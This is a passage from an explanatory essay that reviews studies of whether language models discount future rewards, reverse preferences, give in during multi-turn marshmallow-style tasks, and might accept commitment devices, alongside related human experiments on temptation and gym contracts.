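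Even a complete reversal could come from judging by similarity rather than from a discount curve. Malberg and colleagues base their test on work by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who argued that people often decide this way. Thirty days and 31 days look almost the same, so the chooser ignores the dates and takes the larger sum, but today and tomorrow look different, so the date matters. A language model could follow the same rule without giving immediate rewards extra value. Researchers could check this by making the one-day gap between the later payments stand out, for example by describing the dates as Friday and Saturday of a given week. If the reversal disappeared, similarity would be the better explanation.

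### Curves fitted to choices

Researchers can also estimate a discount curve from many choices and see which formula fits it best. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues) does this as part of a larger argument that language models have coherent values. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $1,500 at twelve months, a dollar in a year is worth 1,000/1,500, or about 67 cents, to the model today. The values for all the delays form the model's discount curve.

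A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount curve closely, and an exponential function fitted it poorly. The two formulas differ most at long delays. If a dollar delayed by one year is worth 67 cents today under both, a dollar delayed by five years is worth 29 cents under the hyperbola and only 13 under the exponential. A hyperbolic chooser would accept about $3,500 in five years instead of $1,000 now, whereas an exponential chooser would need about $7,600.

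The hyperbola fitted better in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that researchers use to measure general capability. The correlation between MMLU score and the hyperbola's error was −0.58. Mazeika and colleagues also write that exponential fits become less accurate in larger models, but the correlation they report for the exponential error is only 0.09, which is close to no relationship. They left out models whose choices did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend applies only to models with fairly orderly answers.

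They conclude that more capable models place considerable weight on the future, but that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve alone. A hyperbola flattens at long delays, but how much value is left by then depends on k. On a perfectly hyperbolic curve with a k of 1 per month, a dollar in five years would be worth less than 2 cents today.

The shape doesn't establish a preference reversal either. Every question offered the $1,000 immediately, so to predict what a model would choose between payments in 48 and 60 months, we have to assume that it discounts both to the present using the same curve. People may do something like this, but a model may work out its answer in another way.

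### Simple interest

The hyperbola is also the formula for present value under simple interest. An account that pays simple interest at a rate k adds the same amount in every period, so $1 grows to 1 + kd dollars after d periods. The sum needed today to produce x dollars at that date is

V = x / (1 + kd)

which is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Under compound interest at a rate r, $1 grows to (1 + r)^d dollars, and the present value is x / (1 + r)^d. That is exponential discounting with δ = 1/(1 + r).

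A model that required an extra $40 for each month of delay would therefore produce a perfect hyperbola in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, with a k of 0.04 a month. It could do this by multiplying a monthly amount by the number of months, without any bias toward immediate rewards. Multiplying is easier than compounding, especially for a model that has to answer without writing out any working. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's curve arose this way, but the curve alone can't rule it out.

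Whether such a model would also reverse its preferences depends on how it does the calculation. At 10% simple interest a year, it takes $100 now over $108 in a year, because the $108 is worth only $98.20 today. If both payments are moved ten years later and the model converts each to its value today, the $100 is worth $50 and the $108 is worth $51.40, so its preference reverses and it chooses the $108. If it instead reasons that $100 received in ten years would earn $10 over the following year, which is more than the extra $8, it takes the $100 both times. Both methods use the same interest rate and produce the same curve when one payment is immediate.

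### Beta and delta from two answers

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, estimated beta and delta separately. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, questions from a survey previously conducted in 53 countries. In two of the questions, the models gave the sums, X in one year and Y in ten years, that would be as attractive as $100 now. They were told that no calculation was needed. Each model answered the survey 100 times, and Erdem and Ashok used the median answers.

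In the beta-delta model, the two answers give two equations:

100 = β · δ · X

100 = β · δ^10 · Y

Dividing the first by the second removes beta, which reduces both future payments by the same factor. What remains is the discounting over the nine years between them:

δ = (X / Y)^(1/9)

Putting this value back into the first equation gives

β = 100 / (δ · X)

The models' median answers were between $100 and $110 for one year (X) and between $150 and $310 for ten (Y). With these values, the formulas give each model a delta between 0.88 and 0.97. A delta above 1 would mean that a model accepted less money in ten years than in one. Yet Erdem and Ashok report a delta above 1 for four of the seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) and treat it as a sign of incoherent reasoning.

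The source of the error, if it is one, is hard to find. Inverting the fraction would have put all seven models above 1, but only four are. Calculating delta for each of the 100 runs before taking the median could give a different result, but only if the amount in a model's response was lower for ten years than for one year in about half of its runs.

The same problem affects beta. According to the text, only Gemini has an implausible beta, at 1.13, which would mean it gave extra weight to the future. That figure fits the table if Gemini asked for $100 in one year and about $310 in ten. But the mean and median one-year answers in the table are possible only if three models asked for about $100, three for about $105 and one for $110. All three models that asked for $100 should then have a beta above 1, because they wanted nothing extra for waiting one year and at least $50 extra for waiting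 ten.

Interest calculations would explain several of these answers. The lowest ten-year sum, $150, is what $100 becomes at 5% simple interest. The median, $259, is what $100 becomes at 10% compound interest, and the highest, $310, is within a dollar of the result at 12% compound interest. These matches could be coincidences, but $259 is an odd sum to reach without calculating. The next table shows the beta and delta that different calculations would produce.

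| How the chooser arrives at the sums | One year (X) | Ten years (Y) | Delta | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% compound interest | $105 | $163 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10% compound interest | $110 | $259 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10% simple interest | $110 | $200 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 20% simple interest | $120 | $300 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5% for one year, 10% compound for ten | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Nothing for one year, 12% compound for ten | $100 | $310 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
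| A flat 30% for any delay | $130 | $130 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Compound interest at a constant rate always gives a beta of 1, but simple interest always gives a lower beta, which falls as the rate rises. At 10%, it is 0.97, almost the same as the 0.974 that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated for people dividing money between dates. A researcher who saw only the two sums could therefore mistake a model's use of simple interest for slight present bias.

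A beta above 1 has an equally ordinary explanation. A financial adviser might expect a savings account to pay 5% over one year and shares to return 10% a year over ten. Someone who discounted at those rates would have a beta of 1.05 without any psychological preference for the future.

The flat 30% in the last row is the crude rule that could account for the Qwen models' uneven discount rates. It produces the lowest beta in the table, below the 0.8 of the present-biased chooser in the first section's example, but it never produces a reversal. Given a choice between $100 and $120 a year later, a language model following this rule takes the $100 whether it is available now or in ten years. The beta-delta model, with the values in that row, wrongly predicts that the language model would wait for the $120 when the $100 is ten years away.

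The formulas can't distinguish present bias from simple interest using the two sums alone, whether the answers come from people or models. For the 53 countries and seven models together, the median answers were $200 for one year and $1,000 for ten, which gives a beta of 0.60. Simple interest at 100% a year would give $200 and $1,100, and the same beta. Few people are likely to have made that calculation, so present bias is a more natural reading of their answers than of those from a model that can calculate compound interest.

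### Stated amounts and choices

Psychologists also use the term "preference reversal" for a difference, unrelated to time, between how people rank options when choosing and when pricing them. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. If models do this too, the amounts they state may be a poor guide to what they would choose.

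The survey also asked the models to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, which provides a check. Erdem and Ashok record each model's median choice as 0 or 1. Their table does not show which number stands for which option, but the average of 0.7 means that five models chose one option and two chose the other, so at least two took the $3,400.

The models' stated amounts imply that they should wait for the $3,800 rather than take the $3,400. None of the seven asked for more than $110 in a year in place of $100 now, and even a model that wanted that full 10% for waiting a single month would need only $3,740 to give up $3,400. No value of beta fits both answers if delta is 1 or less. Two of the seven models, and possibly five, therefore chose less patiently than their stated amounts imply.

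### Why the results disagree

The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | When the earlier payment arrives | Form of the answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Today, then in 30 days, in one prompt | A choice, then a short explanation | Three of the four largest models usually reversed |
| Malberg and colleagues | Immediately, then far in the future, in separate calls | Free reasoning, then a seven-point scale | A small average shift towards the immediate reward |
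| Mazeika and colleagues | Always immediately | A choice between two options | A hyperbola fits GPT-4o and other capable models |
| Erdem and Ashok | Always immediately | A sum of money | Beta between 0.94 and 1.13, calculated from their table |

Differences between models can't account for all of the disagreement, because Gemini 1.5 Pro appears in both of the first two studies. It reversed its preference every time when it saw both halves of a published example together, but its choices barely shifted on average when it saw unfamiliar cases one at a time and could reason first. At least three things changed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Recognition of the published example would explain the contrast well, but so would the extra reasoning, since a model that reasons first can work out that 10% for one day is an exceptional return.

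The length of the delay probably matters too. A beta-delta chooser reverses on the textbook question only if its beta is below about 0.91. The betas implied by Erdem and Ashok's table, for delays of one and ten years, are all higher than that. Over such long delays, a model can base its answer on an interest rate learned from financial text. There is no customary interest rate for waiting until tomorrow, so a model may rely instead on what people usually say about having money today.

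An experiment could separate these explanations by varying when the earlier payment arrives. If the choice is between $100 and $110 one day later, a hyperbolic discounter with a k above 0.1 per day values the two equally when the $100 is 10 − 1/k days away, and prefers to wait when it is further away. With a k of 0.2, the switch comes at five days, and it comes within ten days however large k is. A beta-delta chooser with a delta close to 1 switches as soon as the $100 is no longer immediate. A model that only reproduces the published example might reverse at 30 days and choose erratically at 3 or 12.

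The experimenter would need to ask about each date in a fresh call, alternate the order of the options and repeat the series with sums that don't come from a well-known article. Running the series with and without written reasoning would show whether calculation removes the effect. Current models would also be worth including, since the two direct tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

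## Waiting tasks that run over many turns

The questions about money involve one decision or two unconnected ones. In a waiting task, the smaller reward stays available, and the model has to turn it down on every turn to earn the larger one. A model can therefore wait at first and give in later, as people do when their plans fail.

### A student who puts off a report

*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) took an early step towards such a task by adapting an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. A student has four days to write a report and misses the film shown on the day she writes it. The films get better, so her loss from missing one is 1 on the first day, then 2, 4 and 7. She gets credit for the report at the end whichever day she picks, so only these losses matter.

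A student without present bias writes the report on day 1. Suppose she has a beta of 0.4, a delta of 1 and no insight into her bias. On day 1 she compares a cost of 1 now with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 tomorrow, and plans to write tomorrow. On day 2 she compares 2 with 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and postpones again. On day 3 she compares 4 with 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and postpones once more, so she has to miss the best film on day 4. A sophisticated student with the same beta knows on day 2 that she would not write on day 3 either, so she compares 2 with the 2.8 of waiting until day 4 and writes the report that day.

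Coletta and colleagues used a single prompt instead of taking GPT-4 through the four days turn by turn. They told it to impersonate a student who loves films and to complete a sentence saying on which day the student writes the report. They collected ten answers for each of three grade averages. Students with higher grades wrote the report on the first day more often. With a ten-day deadline that pattern disappeared, although the students with low grades were still the most likely to leave the report until the last day. They also told GPT-4 that grades measure commitment to academic work, so it hardly had to infer which students would procrastinate.

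A single answer can't show a plan failing. If someone asked the naive student on day 1 when she will write, she would say "day 2", because she intends to write then. An answer of "day 4" is a prediction of when she will actually write, and anyone who has read about procrastinating students could make it.

The same limit applies to their version of Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, in which GPT-4 played a child who could have one candy now or two in two hours. Out of ten answers for each age, it never chose to wait as a two-year-old, chose to wait twice as a three-year-old, and always chose to wait as a four- or five-year-old. When the wait was only 15 minutes, it chose to wait twice as a two-year-old and eight times as a three-year-old.

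Coletta and colleagues also changed the details to see whether GPT-4 was repeating the published results. Playing a five-year-old, it took the candy at once when the delayed reward was two bitter melons or the wait was two years, which suggests that it was not just repeating them. But it also chose to wait two months for a second candy, and two hours for a second bitter melon while playing a child who dislikes bitter food.

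### The marshmallow test, minute by minute

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, turned the marshmallow test into a series of decisions. They ran many copies of one small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each copy, called an agent, plays a character. An agent starts with one marshmallow and gets two if it lasts 20 minutes without eating it. It scores 1 point for eating early, no matter when, and 2 for lasting to the end.

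Every minute, the software reports how much time has passed and shows the agent its earlier answers. The agent writes a thought about its character and its situation. It can then ask itself a few questions, using a tool that has no effect on the marshmallow or the clock. After another thought, it must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and the run ends if it eats.

The researchers varied four features of the prompt. The prompt described the character as a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. The character craved sweets, liked them, was neutral about them or had no stated appetite. The self-questioning was compulsory or optional. The agent either acted alone or saw what the other five agents in its group had done. These features combine in 64 ways, so the 19,200 runs come to 300 per combination.

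At the first opportunity, 12.5% of the agents ate the marshmallow. Another 11.6% ate it later, and 75.9% waited until the end. The average wait was 14.8 minutes, counting agents that never ate as waiting the full time. The paper also gives 14.8 minutes as the median time to eating, which can't be right because three quarters of the agents never ate.

Only an extremely impatient chooser would eat at once. A hyperbolic discounter prefers one marshmallow now to two in 20 minutes only if k is above 0.05 a minute, or 72 a day. The human comparison group in Kirby's study of money had a k of 0.013 a day. A beta-delta chooser with a delta of 1 would eat at once only if beta were below 0.5, which is lower than any of the human estimates given so far.

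Giving in after an initial wait is even harder to explain by discounting. The second marshmallow gets closer every minute, while the first is immediate throughout, so waiting becomes steadily more attractive. A chooser that waits at the start should therefore keep waiting, whether its discount curve is exponential, hyperbolic or beta-delta. A child may still change her mind because she doesn't know when the experimenter will come back or because waiting is harder than she expected. The agents, however, knew the deadline and had no appetite that could grow.

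Most of the eating happened early, but temptation need not have faded or resolve grown. Suppose 24% of the agents had a 50% chance of eating in each minute and the others never ate. In the first minute 12% of all agents would eat, then 6%, then 3%, and soon almost all of the 24% would have eaten. The total who ate would be 24% and the average wait about 14.9 minutes, close to the published figures. The real agents must have differed in more ways than this, but the overall results fit a mix of agents whose inclinations never change.

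### What made agents eat sooner

Manakina and colleagues compared the conditions by estimating the hazard, which is the probability that an agent eats in the current minute if it has waited until then. They reported the differences as odds ratios, which divide the odds of eating in one condition by the odds in another. The odds are the probability of eating divided by the probability of not eating.

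The character's age had by far the largest effect. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 7.6 times as high for a senior as for an adult. The ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds, except when eating is very rare. If an adult had a 1% chance of eating in some minute, a child would have a 40% chance. A character that craved sweets had about five times the odds of eating of one with no stated appetite, and more than 30 times the odds of one described as neutral.

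When the researchers left both age and appetite out of the prompt, almost every agent waited, regardless of whether it could see others or had to question itself. Removing only one of the two also raised the share that waited to the end. Gemini therefore waits by default in this task, and nearly all the eating depends on the character it plays. This is directly relevant to whether such behaviour is imitation.

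Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help agents wait. The share of agents that lasted fell from 77.6% with optional questions to 74.1% with compulsory ones. Nearly two thirds of that gap appeared at the first decision, when 11.4% ate with optional questions and 13.6% with compulsory ones. So compulsory questioning mostly affected the first decision and had little effect on later ones.

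Manakina and colleagues suggest that deliberating drew attention to the temptation. Children similarly give in sooner when they think about how the treat tastes. A simpler possibility is that extra writing gave the agents' characters more influence over the answer, because their thoughts restated those characters in phrases such as "I crave sweets". Requiring some agents to ask questions about an unrelated subject would help separate the two explanations.

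Seeing other agents raised the odds of eating by about 28%. The practical difference was small, since 76.3% of the isolated agents lasted without eating, compared with 75.4% of those that saw other agents. An odds ratio can look large beside such a gap because many of the characters almost never ate in either condition. The result does not establish that agents copied one another, because nobody had acted yet at the first decision and the statistical model does not account for how many peers each agent had seen eating when it compares the two conditions.

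### The same task with eight models

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) extended the experiment to eight models and 84,540 runs. They describe the choice as claiming or deferring a reward, but the models still answered "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Most are small, and several date from 2024.

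The two papers very probably report the same Gemini runs. Both report exactly 15 invalid runs. In the first, 4,619 Gemini agents ate the marshmallow, and the second labels the reasons of 4,545. The other 74 could easily be among the 245 cases, across all eight models, that fitted no label. The second study therefore adds evidence about seven other models but doesn't independently confirm the Gemini result.

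Across all eight models, 14,025 agents (16.6%) ate the marshmallow. The paper gives 17.6%, which appears to be an average over conditions. Gemini and DeepSeek account for more than half of the labelled cases, and GPT-4o mini for only 15. The next table shows how much each change in the prompt multiplied the odds of eating.

| Change in the prompt | Gemini alone | Eight models together |
|---|---|---|
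| Child instead of adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Craving instead of no stated appetite | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Compulsory instead of optional questions | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Seeing other agents instead of being alone | 1.28 | 1.01 |

Only the effects of the character remain large in the wider sample. The effect of seeing other agents disappears, and the effect of compulsory questions becomes small. The pooled figures probably include the Gemini runs, in which case the average effect of compulsory questions in the other seven models is even smaller. Neither result is a sound basis for general claims about how language models respond to other agents or to reflection.

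The models also differed in when they gave in. Gemini mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes. Llama and Devstral gave in more often again near the end, when the larger reward was almost due. In one example, GPT-4o mini played an adult who was neutral about sweets, waited alone for 16 minutes and ate the marshmallow in the 17th. No ordinary discount function could produce that choice in an agent that had been willing to wait the full 20 minutes.

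### The reasons agents gave

Bogdanov and colleagues examined the last thought each agent wrote before eating. Two of them read 100 of these thoughts and sorted the reasons into seven types. They then had another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, label the rest, and found good agreement when they checked 200 of its labels by hand.

| Stated reason for eating | Share of labelled cases |
|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% |
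| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% |
| Permission, rules or what one should do | 12.8% |
| Fatigue or boredom | 10.6% |
| What other agents were doing | 2.5% |
| Misunderstanding the rules | 1.6% |
| A special opportunity | 0.8% |

The reasons agents gave for eating suited their characters. Agents playing children cited impulse 54% of the time and costs and benefits 12% of the time. For agents playing seniors, the figures were 19% and 64%. The cost-benefit explanations are odd because waiting reliably doubles the reward, and they suggest that the agents were giving a reason their character might give rather than reporting a calculation.

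The reasons also changed over time. In the first six steps, 43% of the agents that ate cited impulse. In the last six, 16% cited impulse, 20% cited fatigue, and 42% cited costs and benefits. Nothing in a language model gets tired over twenty short messages, though the pattern resembles a person growing tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models learned from human writing how people talk about self-control. They add that the task limits the available reasons, since an agent can't plausibly complain about a long wait in the first minute.

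The mix of models may also explain some of the change. Gemini agents gave in early and often cited impulse, while Llama and Devstral agents accounted for many of the late cases and cited fatigue more often than most. The overall proportions could therefore shift over time even if no model changed how it explained itself.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that thoughts with more reasoning words, such as "because", "if" and "however", contained more contradictions, meaning arguments both for waiting and for eating. The relationship is very weak, with a correlation of 0.04, and contradictions appeared in under 2% of even the quarter of thoughts that had the most such words. It is also partly a product of the measure, because people use "but" and "however" to join opposing arguments. These written contradictions are therefore poor evidence of an internal conflict. The analysis also covers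 only agents that ate, so it can't show whether reasoning made eating more likely.

### Short-sighted play without impatience

An agent may take a small reward early because it is impatient, because it failed to look ahead, or because it chose at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, built a statistical model that allows for all three. They applied it to three open language models with around 30 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8), which played three games about shared resources, each lasting one to five rounds.

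In their model, the probability that an agent chooses an action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · F(a) + ω · S(a)] + ε / n

Here F(a) is the probability of choosing a when the agent considers all the remaining rounds, with later gains discounted by a factor delta. S(a) is the probability when it considers only the next step. The agent looks one step ahead in a share ω of its decisions. In a share ε it ignores the values and picks one of the n available actions at random. F and S also both depend on two other parameters, one for how closely the agent's choices follow the values and one for how strongly it tends to repeat its previous action.

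An agent that always looks one step ahead behaves like one with a delta of zero, so a single decision can't distinguish short-sightedness from complete impatience. Suppose an agent in a fishing game can catch 10 fish now and empty the lake, or catch 6 now and 6 next year. With a delta of 0.5, the second plan is worth 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, so the agent takes the 10. An agent that considers only this year also takes the 10, although it might value next year's fish fully if it considered them. If next year's catch rises to 20, the second plan is worth 16 to the agent with a delta of 0.5, so it catches only 6 now, while the short-sighted agent still compares 10 with 6 and empties the lake.

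The marshmallow benchmark always offered 2 points for waiting until the end, so it can't provide this comparison. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees 1 point for eating and nothing for waiting, so it would eat at once even if it were perfectly patient.

Random choices also add up. An agent that answered at random in 2% of minutes would eat in 1% of them, because half of its random answers would be "I wait". Over 20 decisions, it would have an 18% chance of eating at some point, even if it was never impatient and its resolve never weakened. A constant error rate can't explain why children ate so much more often than adults, but it could explain occasional late choices such as GPT-4o mini's.

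The tendency to repeat an action has the opposite effect. After ten minutes, an agent's prompt contains ten of its own decisions to wait, and language models often continue patterns in their input. An agent could therefore look steadfast because it is repeating its earlier answers.

When Abels and colleagues fitted preferences and these imperfections together, their model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed full planning and almost no error. The comparison removes all the imperfections together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from discounting, short-sightedness or noise. The researchers also note that different combinations of preferences and decision-making can explain the same choices, so their method can't uniquely separate the two. Fitting only a discount factor to an agent's choices would hide that uncertainty and count any failure to look ahead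 as impatience.

Their results are also a reason to be cautious about questionnaires. In one-off questions with no persona specified, all three models gave their own payoff and a partner's about equal weight, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no future rounds to discount or plan for. This result concerns generosity rather than patience, but it shows that a preference measured with isolated questions need not carry over to a longer task. Models' discount rates in questions about money may not predict how long they wait in other settings either.

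### What would count as a broken plan

The marshmallow benchmark resembles the situation in which people lose self-control more closely than a single question does, but several features of its design prevent it from showing that loss in a model. The agent is only told that minutes are passing. A twenty-minute wait consists of twenty short messages, and the agent does nothing between them. The stated length can still affect the answers, as it did when Coletta and colleagues changed two hours to 15 minutes, but then the model is responding to the description of a wait rather than to an actual one.

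The prompt also pushes many agents towards eating. It describes some of them as children or as craving sweets, and it never states that any agent should wait. An agent that plays a child with a craving and eats the marshmallow has arguably followed its instructions well, but Bogdanov and colleagues call eating a failure and treat it as inconsistency.

Most importantly, no one asked the agents what they intended to do. An agent that eats at the first opportunity has not abandoned any plan. One that answers "I wait" five times and then eats may have intended to last 20 minutes, or may have decided afresh each time. An experimenter could find out by asking, before the first minute, how long the agent intends to wait, and keeping the answer in the prompt. A second group of agents should do the task without being asked, because seeing its own stated intention might push an agent to stick to it.

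A test of present bias would also need a different schedule, because an agent that can take the marshmallow from the start has no chance to plan while both rewards are distant. Suppose the agent can take 100 points at minute 10 or wait until minute 20 for 110. An agent with the same beta and delta as the chooser in the first section's example would plan to wait, then take the 100 at minute 10. It would have no earlier refusals to copy, and varying the larger reward would help distinguish impatience from a failure to look ahead. During the first ten minutes, the experimenter could also offer the agent a way to commit to waiting.

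## Offers of commitment

The chooser from the first section, whose beta is 0.8, would pay up to $8 to remove next year's $100 because she expects to take it. Economists have described another reason to pay for a restriction, even for people who expect to resist the tempting option. In experiments, many people also accept restrictions that can't help them. An experimenter who offers commitment to a language model would have to distinguish these cases.

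### Two reasons to prefer a smaller menu

A menu, in this context, is a set of options from which someone will choose later. If she always picks the option she thinks best, a menu is worth as much to her as the best thing on it, so an extra option can't make it worse. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a formula in which it can. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, another set of lecture slides, explains the formula with a dieter who is choosing a restaurant. Each dish has a long-run value u, which is what it is worth to her when nothing else is available, and a temptation value v. The value of the menu is

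U(menu) = max(u + v) − max v

She eats the dish with the highest sum of u and v, and that sum is the first term. The second term is the temptation value of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

| Dish | Long-run value u | Temptation value v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A menu with only salad is worth 4 − 0 = 4. If the restaurant adds fish, she still eats the salad, but the menu is now worth 4 − 1 = 3 because she has to resist the fish. If it adds the burger instead, she eats the burger, and the menu is worth 5 − 4 = 1. She would therefore pay up to 1 to remove the fish and up to 3 to remove the burger, although only the burger changes what she eats.

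A beta-delta chooser has only the second of these motives. Dean treats her as the limiting case in which temptation is so strong that she always takes the most tempting dish. She would eat the fish from a menu of salad and fish, so that menu is worth 2 to her, the same as fish alone. An option she won't take doesn't lower a menu's value to her, so she has no reason to want it removed.

Asking people to rank three menus helps separate the motives. The dieter who can resist with effort values the menu with only salad at 4, the menu with both dishes at 3 and the menu with only fish at 2. The beta-delta chooser values them at 4, 2 and 2. But a beta-delta chooser who has an even chance of not being tempted on the day would also value the menu with both dishes at 3, the average of 4 and 2. The experimenter therefore also has to ask people what they expect to eat.

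Gul and Pesendorfer's formula models internal conflict as two evaluations that rank the same options differently and together decide the choice. It can explain why someone would pay to remove an option and then resist it when it is available anyway, which the standard beta-delta model can't.

A dieter's willingness to commit doesn't prove that she predicts her own behaviour correctly. In another of Dean's examples, salad has a long-run value of 5 and no temptation value. A burger has a long-run value of 1, and the dieter thinks its temptation value is 5 when it is really 9. She signs a contract to pay $2 if she eats the burger, which lowers both of its values by 2. She expects to choose the salad, because she thinks the burger's total value will be −1 + 3 = 2, compared with 5 for the salad. On the day, the burger's total value is −1 + 7 = 6, so she eats it and pays the $2. She gets a long-run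 value of −1, when without the contract she would have had 1.

Some people want larger menus. Someone choosing now which drinks will be available in March may want both cocoa and lemonade, because she doesn't yet know which she will prefer. This wish for flexibility makes commitment less appealing.

### People who pay to avoid an option they would resist

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people who resist temptation but find it hard to do so. Each of 120 participants at New York University wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then did a dull task, which usually lasted 45 minutes. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second and typed in the latest number at five unannounced moments. Each correct answer earned $2, but anyone who read the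 chosen story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and a choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave a participant the choice regardless of her ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those she had ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe people who had asked not to have the choice but got it anyway.

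Forty-three participants (36%) ranked no access first, the choice second and certain access last, the order that costly self-control predicts. About 8% would have done so if everyone had ranked the menus at random. Only 2.5% ranked the choice equal to certain access, as a beta-delta chooser who expects to give in would. Because a ranking may reflect a trivial preference, Toussaert also asked participants to offer up to 50 cents or ten more minutes on the task for their preferred menus. When she counted only preferences backed by an offer, the share with the self-control ranking fell to 23%.

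Of the 43 self-control types, 27 received the choice of whether to read the story, and only one did. A quarter of the other participants who had the choice read it. Only one of the 43 had predicted that someone with the same ranking would read the story, which counts against the idea that the self-control types were unsure whether they would be tempted.

The self-control types who were more curious about the story were willing to pay more to remove it. This would not be expected if they were simply uninterested in the story, although uninterested people would also have resisted it and might have ranked no access first for simplicity. The evidence that resisting the story hurt performance is weaker. Of the participants with no access, 52% gave five correct answers, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. After Toussaert allowed for differences in their rankings, the gap was about the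 same size but only marginally significant.

Even if a language model waits steadily, it should still get the commitment offer. Most agents in the marshmallow benchmark waited to the end, but the researchers never asked whether the agents would give up anything to have the marshmallow taken away.

### People who accept opposite contracts

Carrera, Royer and colleagues counted 31 studies that offered people commitment in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (2019). On average, 35% of participants agreed to penalties on themselves and 46% agreed to restrict their own options. These figures are surprisingly high, because a little uncertainty about the future should be enough to deter even people who know they are present-biased.

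Suppose that each visit to the gym has a later benefit of 0.8 and an immediate cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person with a beta of 0.8 would want in advance to go whenever the cost is below 0.8, but on the day she goes only when it is below 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Her expected net benefit is about 0.307 per day without a contract, and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.300 with a contract that forces her to go every day. The contract makes her go on some days when she would have wrongly stayed at home, but also on days when she is ill or busy, so she loses slightly overall. Carrera and colleagues show that in this case she should also refuse a penalty of any size for not going.

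They then tested what 1,292 members of a gym in the American Midwest would accept. Participants could take $80 for certain, or $80 only if they visited at least 8 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be larger, so its only possible advantage was as a commitment. With the 8-visit target, 64% of participants chose it, compared with 49% when the target was 12 visits and 32% when it was 16.

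The same people were also offered the opposite contracts, which paid the $80 only if they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 28% and 34% accepted these. People who accepted a contract for more visits were also more likely to accept one for fewer, which is not what we would expect if some people wanted to exercise more and others less. No one can use both 12-visit contracts to control herself, since one pays for reaching 12 visits and the other for staying below 12.

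Random mistakes could produce this result. Suppose that neither contract would benefit anyone, that 80% of people see this and refuse both, and that the other 20% in effect toss a coin for each. Each contract then attracts 10% of people. Since nobody ought to accept, there are no mistaken refusals to offset these acceptances. And 5% of people accept both contracts, five times as many as if the two decisions were unrelated. The same thing happens if some people accept whichever contract they are offered because they want to please the researchers or assume that researchers would only offer them something useful.

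Two further results make it hard to read acceptance as a sign of self-knowledge. When Carrera and colleagues showed some participants their past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated how often they would visit, the share who accepted contracts for more visits fell by 7 percentage points. If people accepted contracts because they were aware of their own bias, that share should have risen. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022), the published version, also reports little association between accepting a contract and either being time-inconsistent or believing oneself to be.

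Charging for commitment removes much of the apparent demand. Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time Inconsistency, Sophistication, and Commitment*, measured how long 87 people in Australia would wait for a larger payment, then offered the time-inconsistent ones a restriction designed to correct their particular bias. Between 16% and 31% accepted when it was free, but only 3% to 7% when it cost $2. Acceptance was unrelated to scores on a memory test, which Zhang and Greiner used as a rough measure of capacity for foresight. Some participants probably also refused the restriction by mistake. When it brought the payment forward by three days as well, in theory every biased participant should have accepted, but about half did.

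Carrera and colleagues suggest a measure that is less sensitive to such errors than a yes-or-no offer, because errors in both directions cancel out. Someone who expects to make seven visits and does not want to change her behaviour should value an extra $1 per visit at about $7. If she would pay more, the difference is what the additional motivation is worth to her. On average, participants valued each extra $1 per visit at between $0.55 and $1.40 more than they expected to earn from it.

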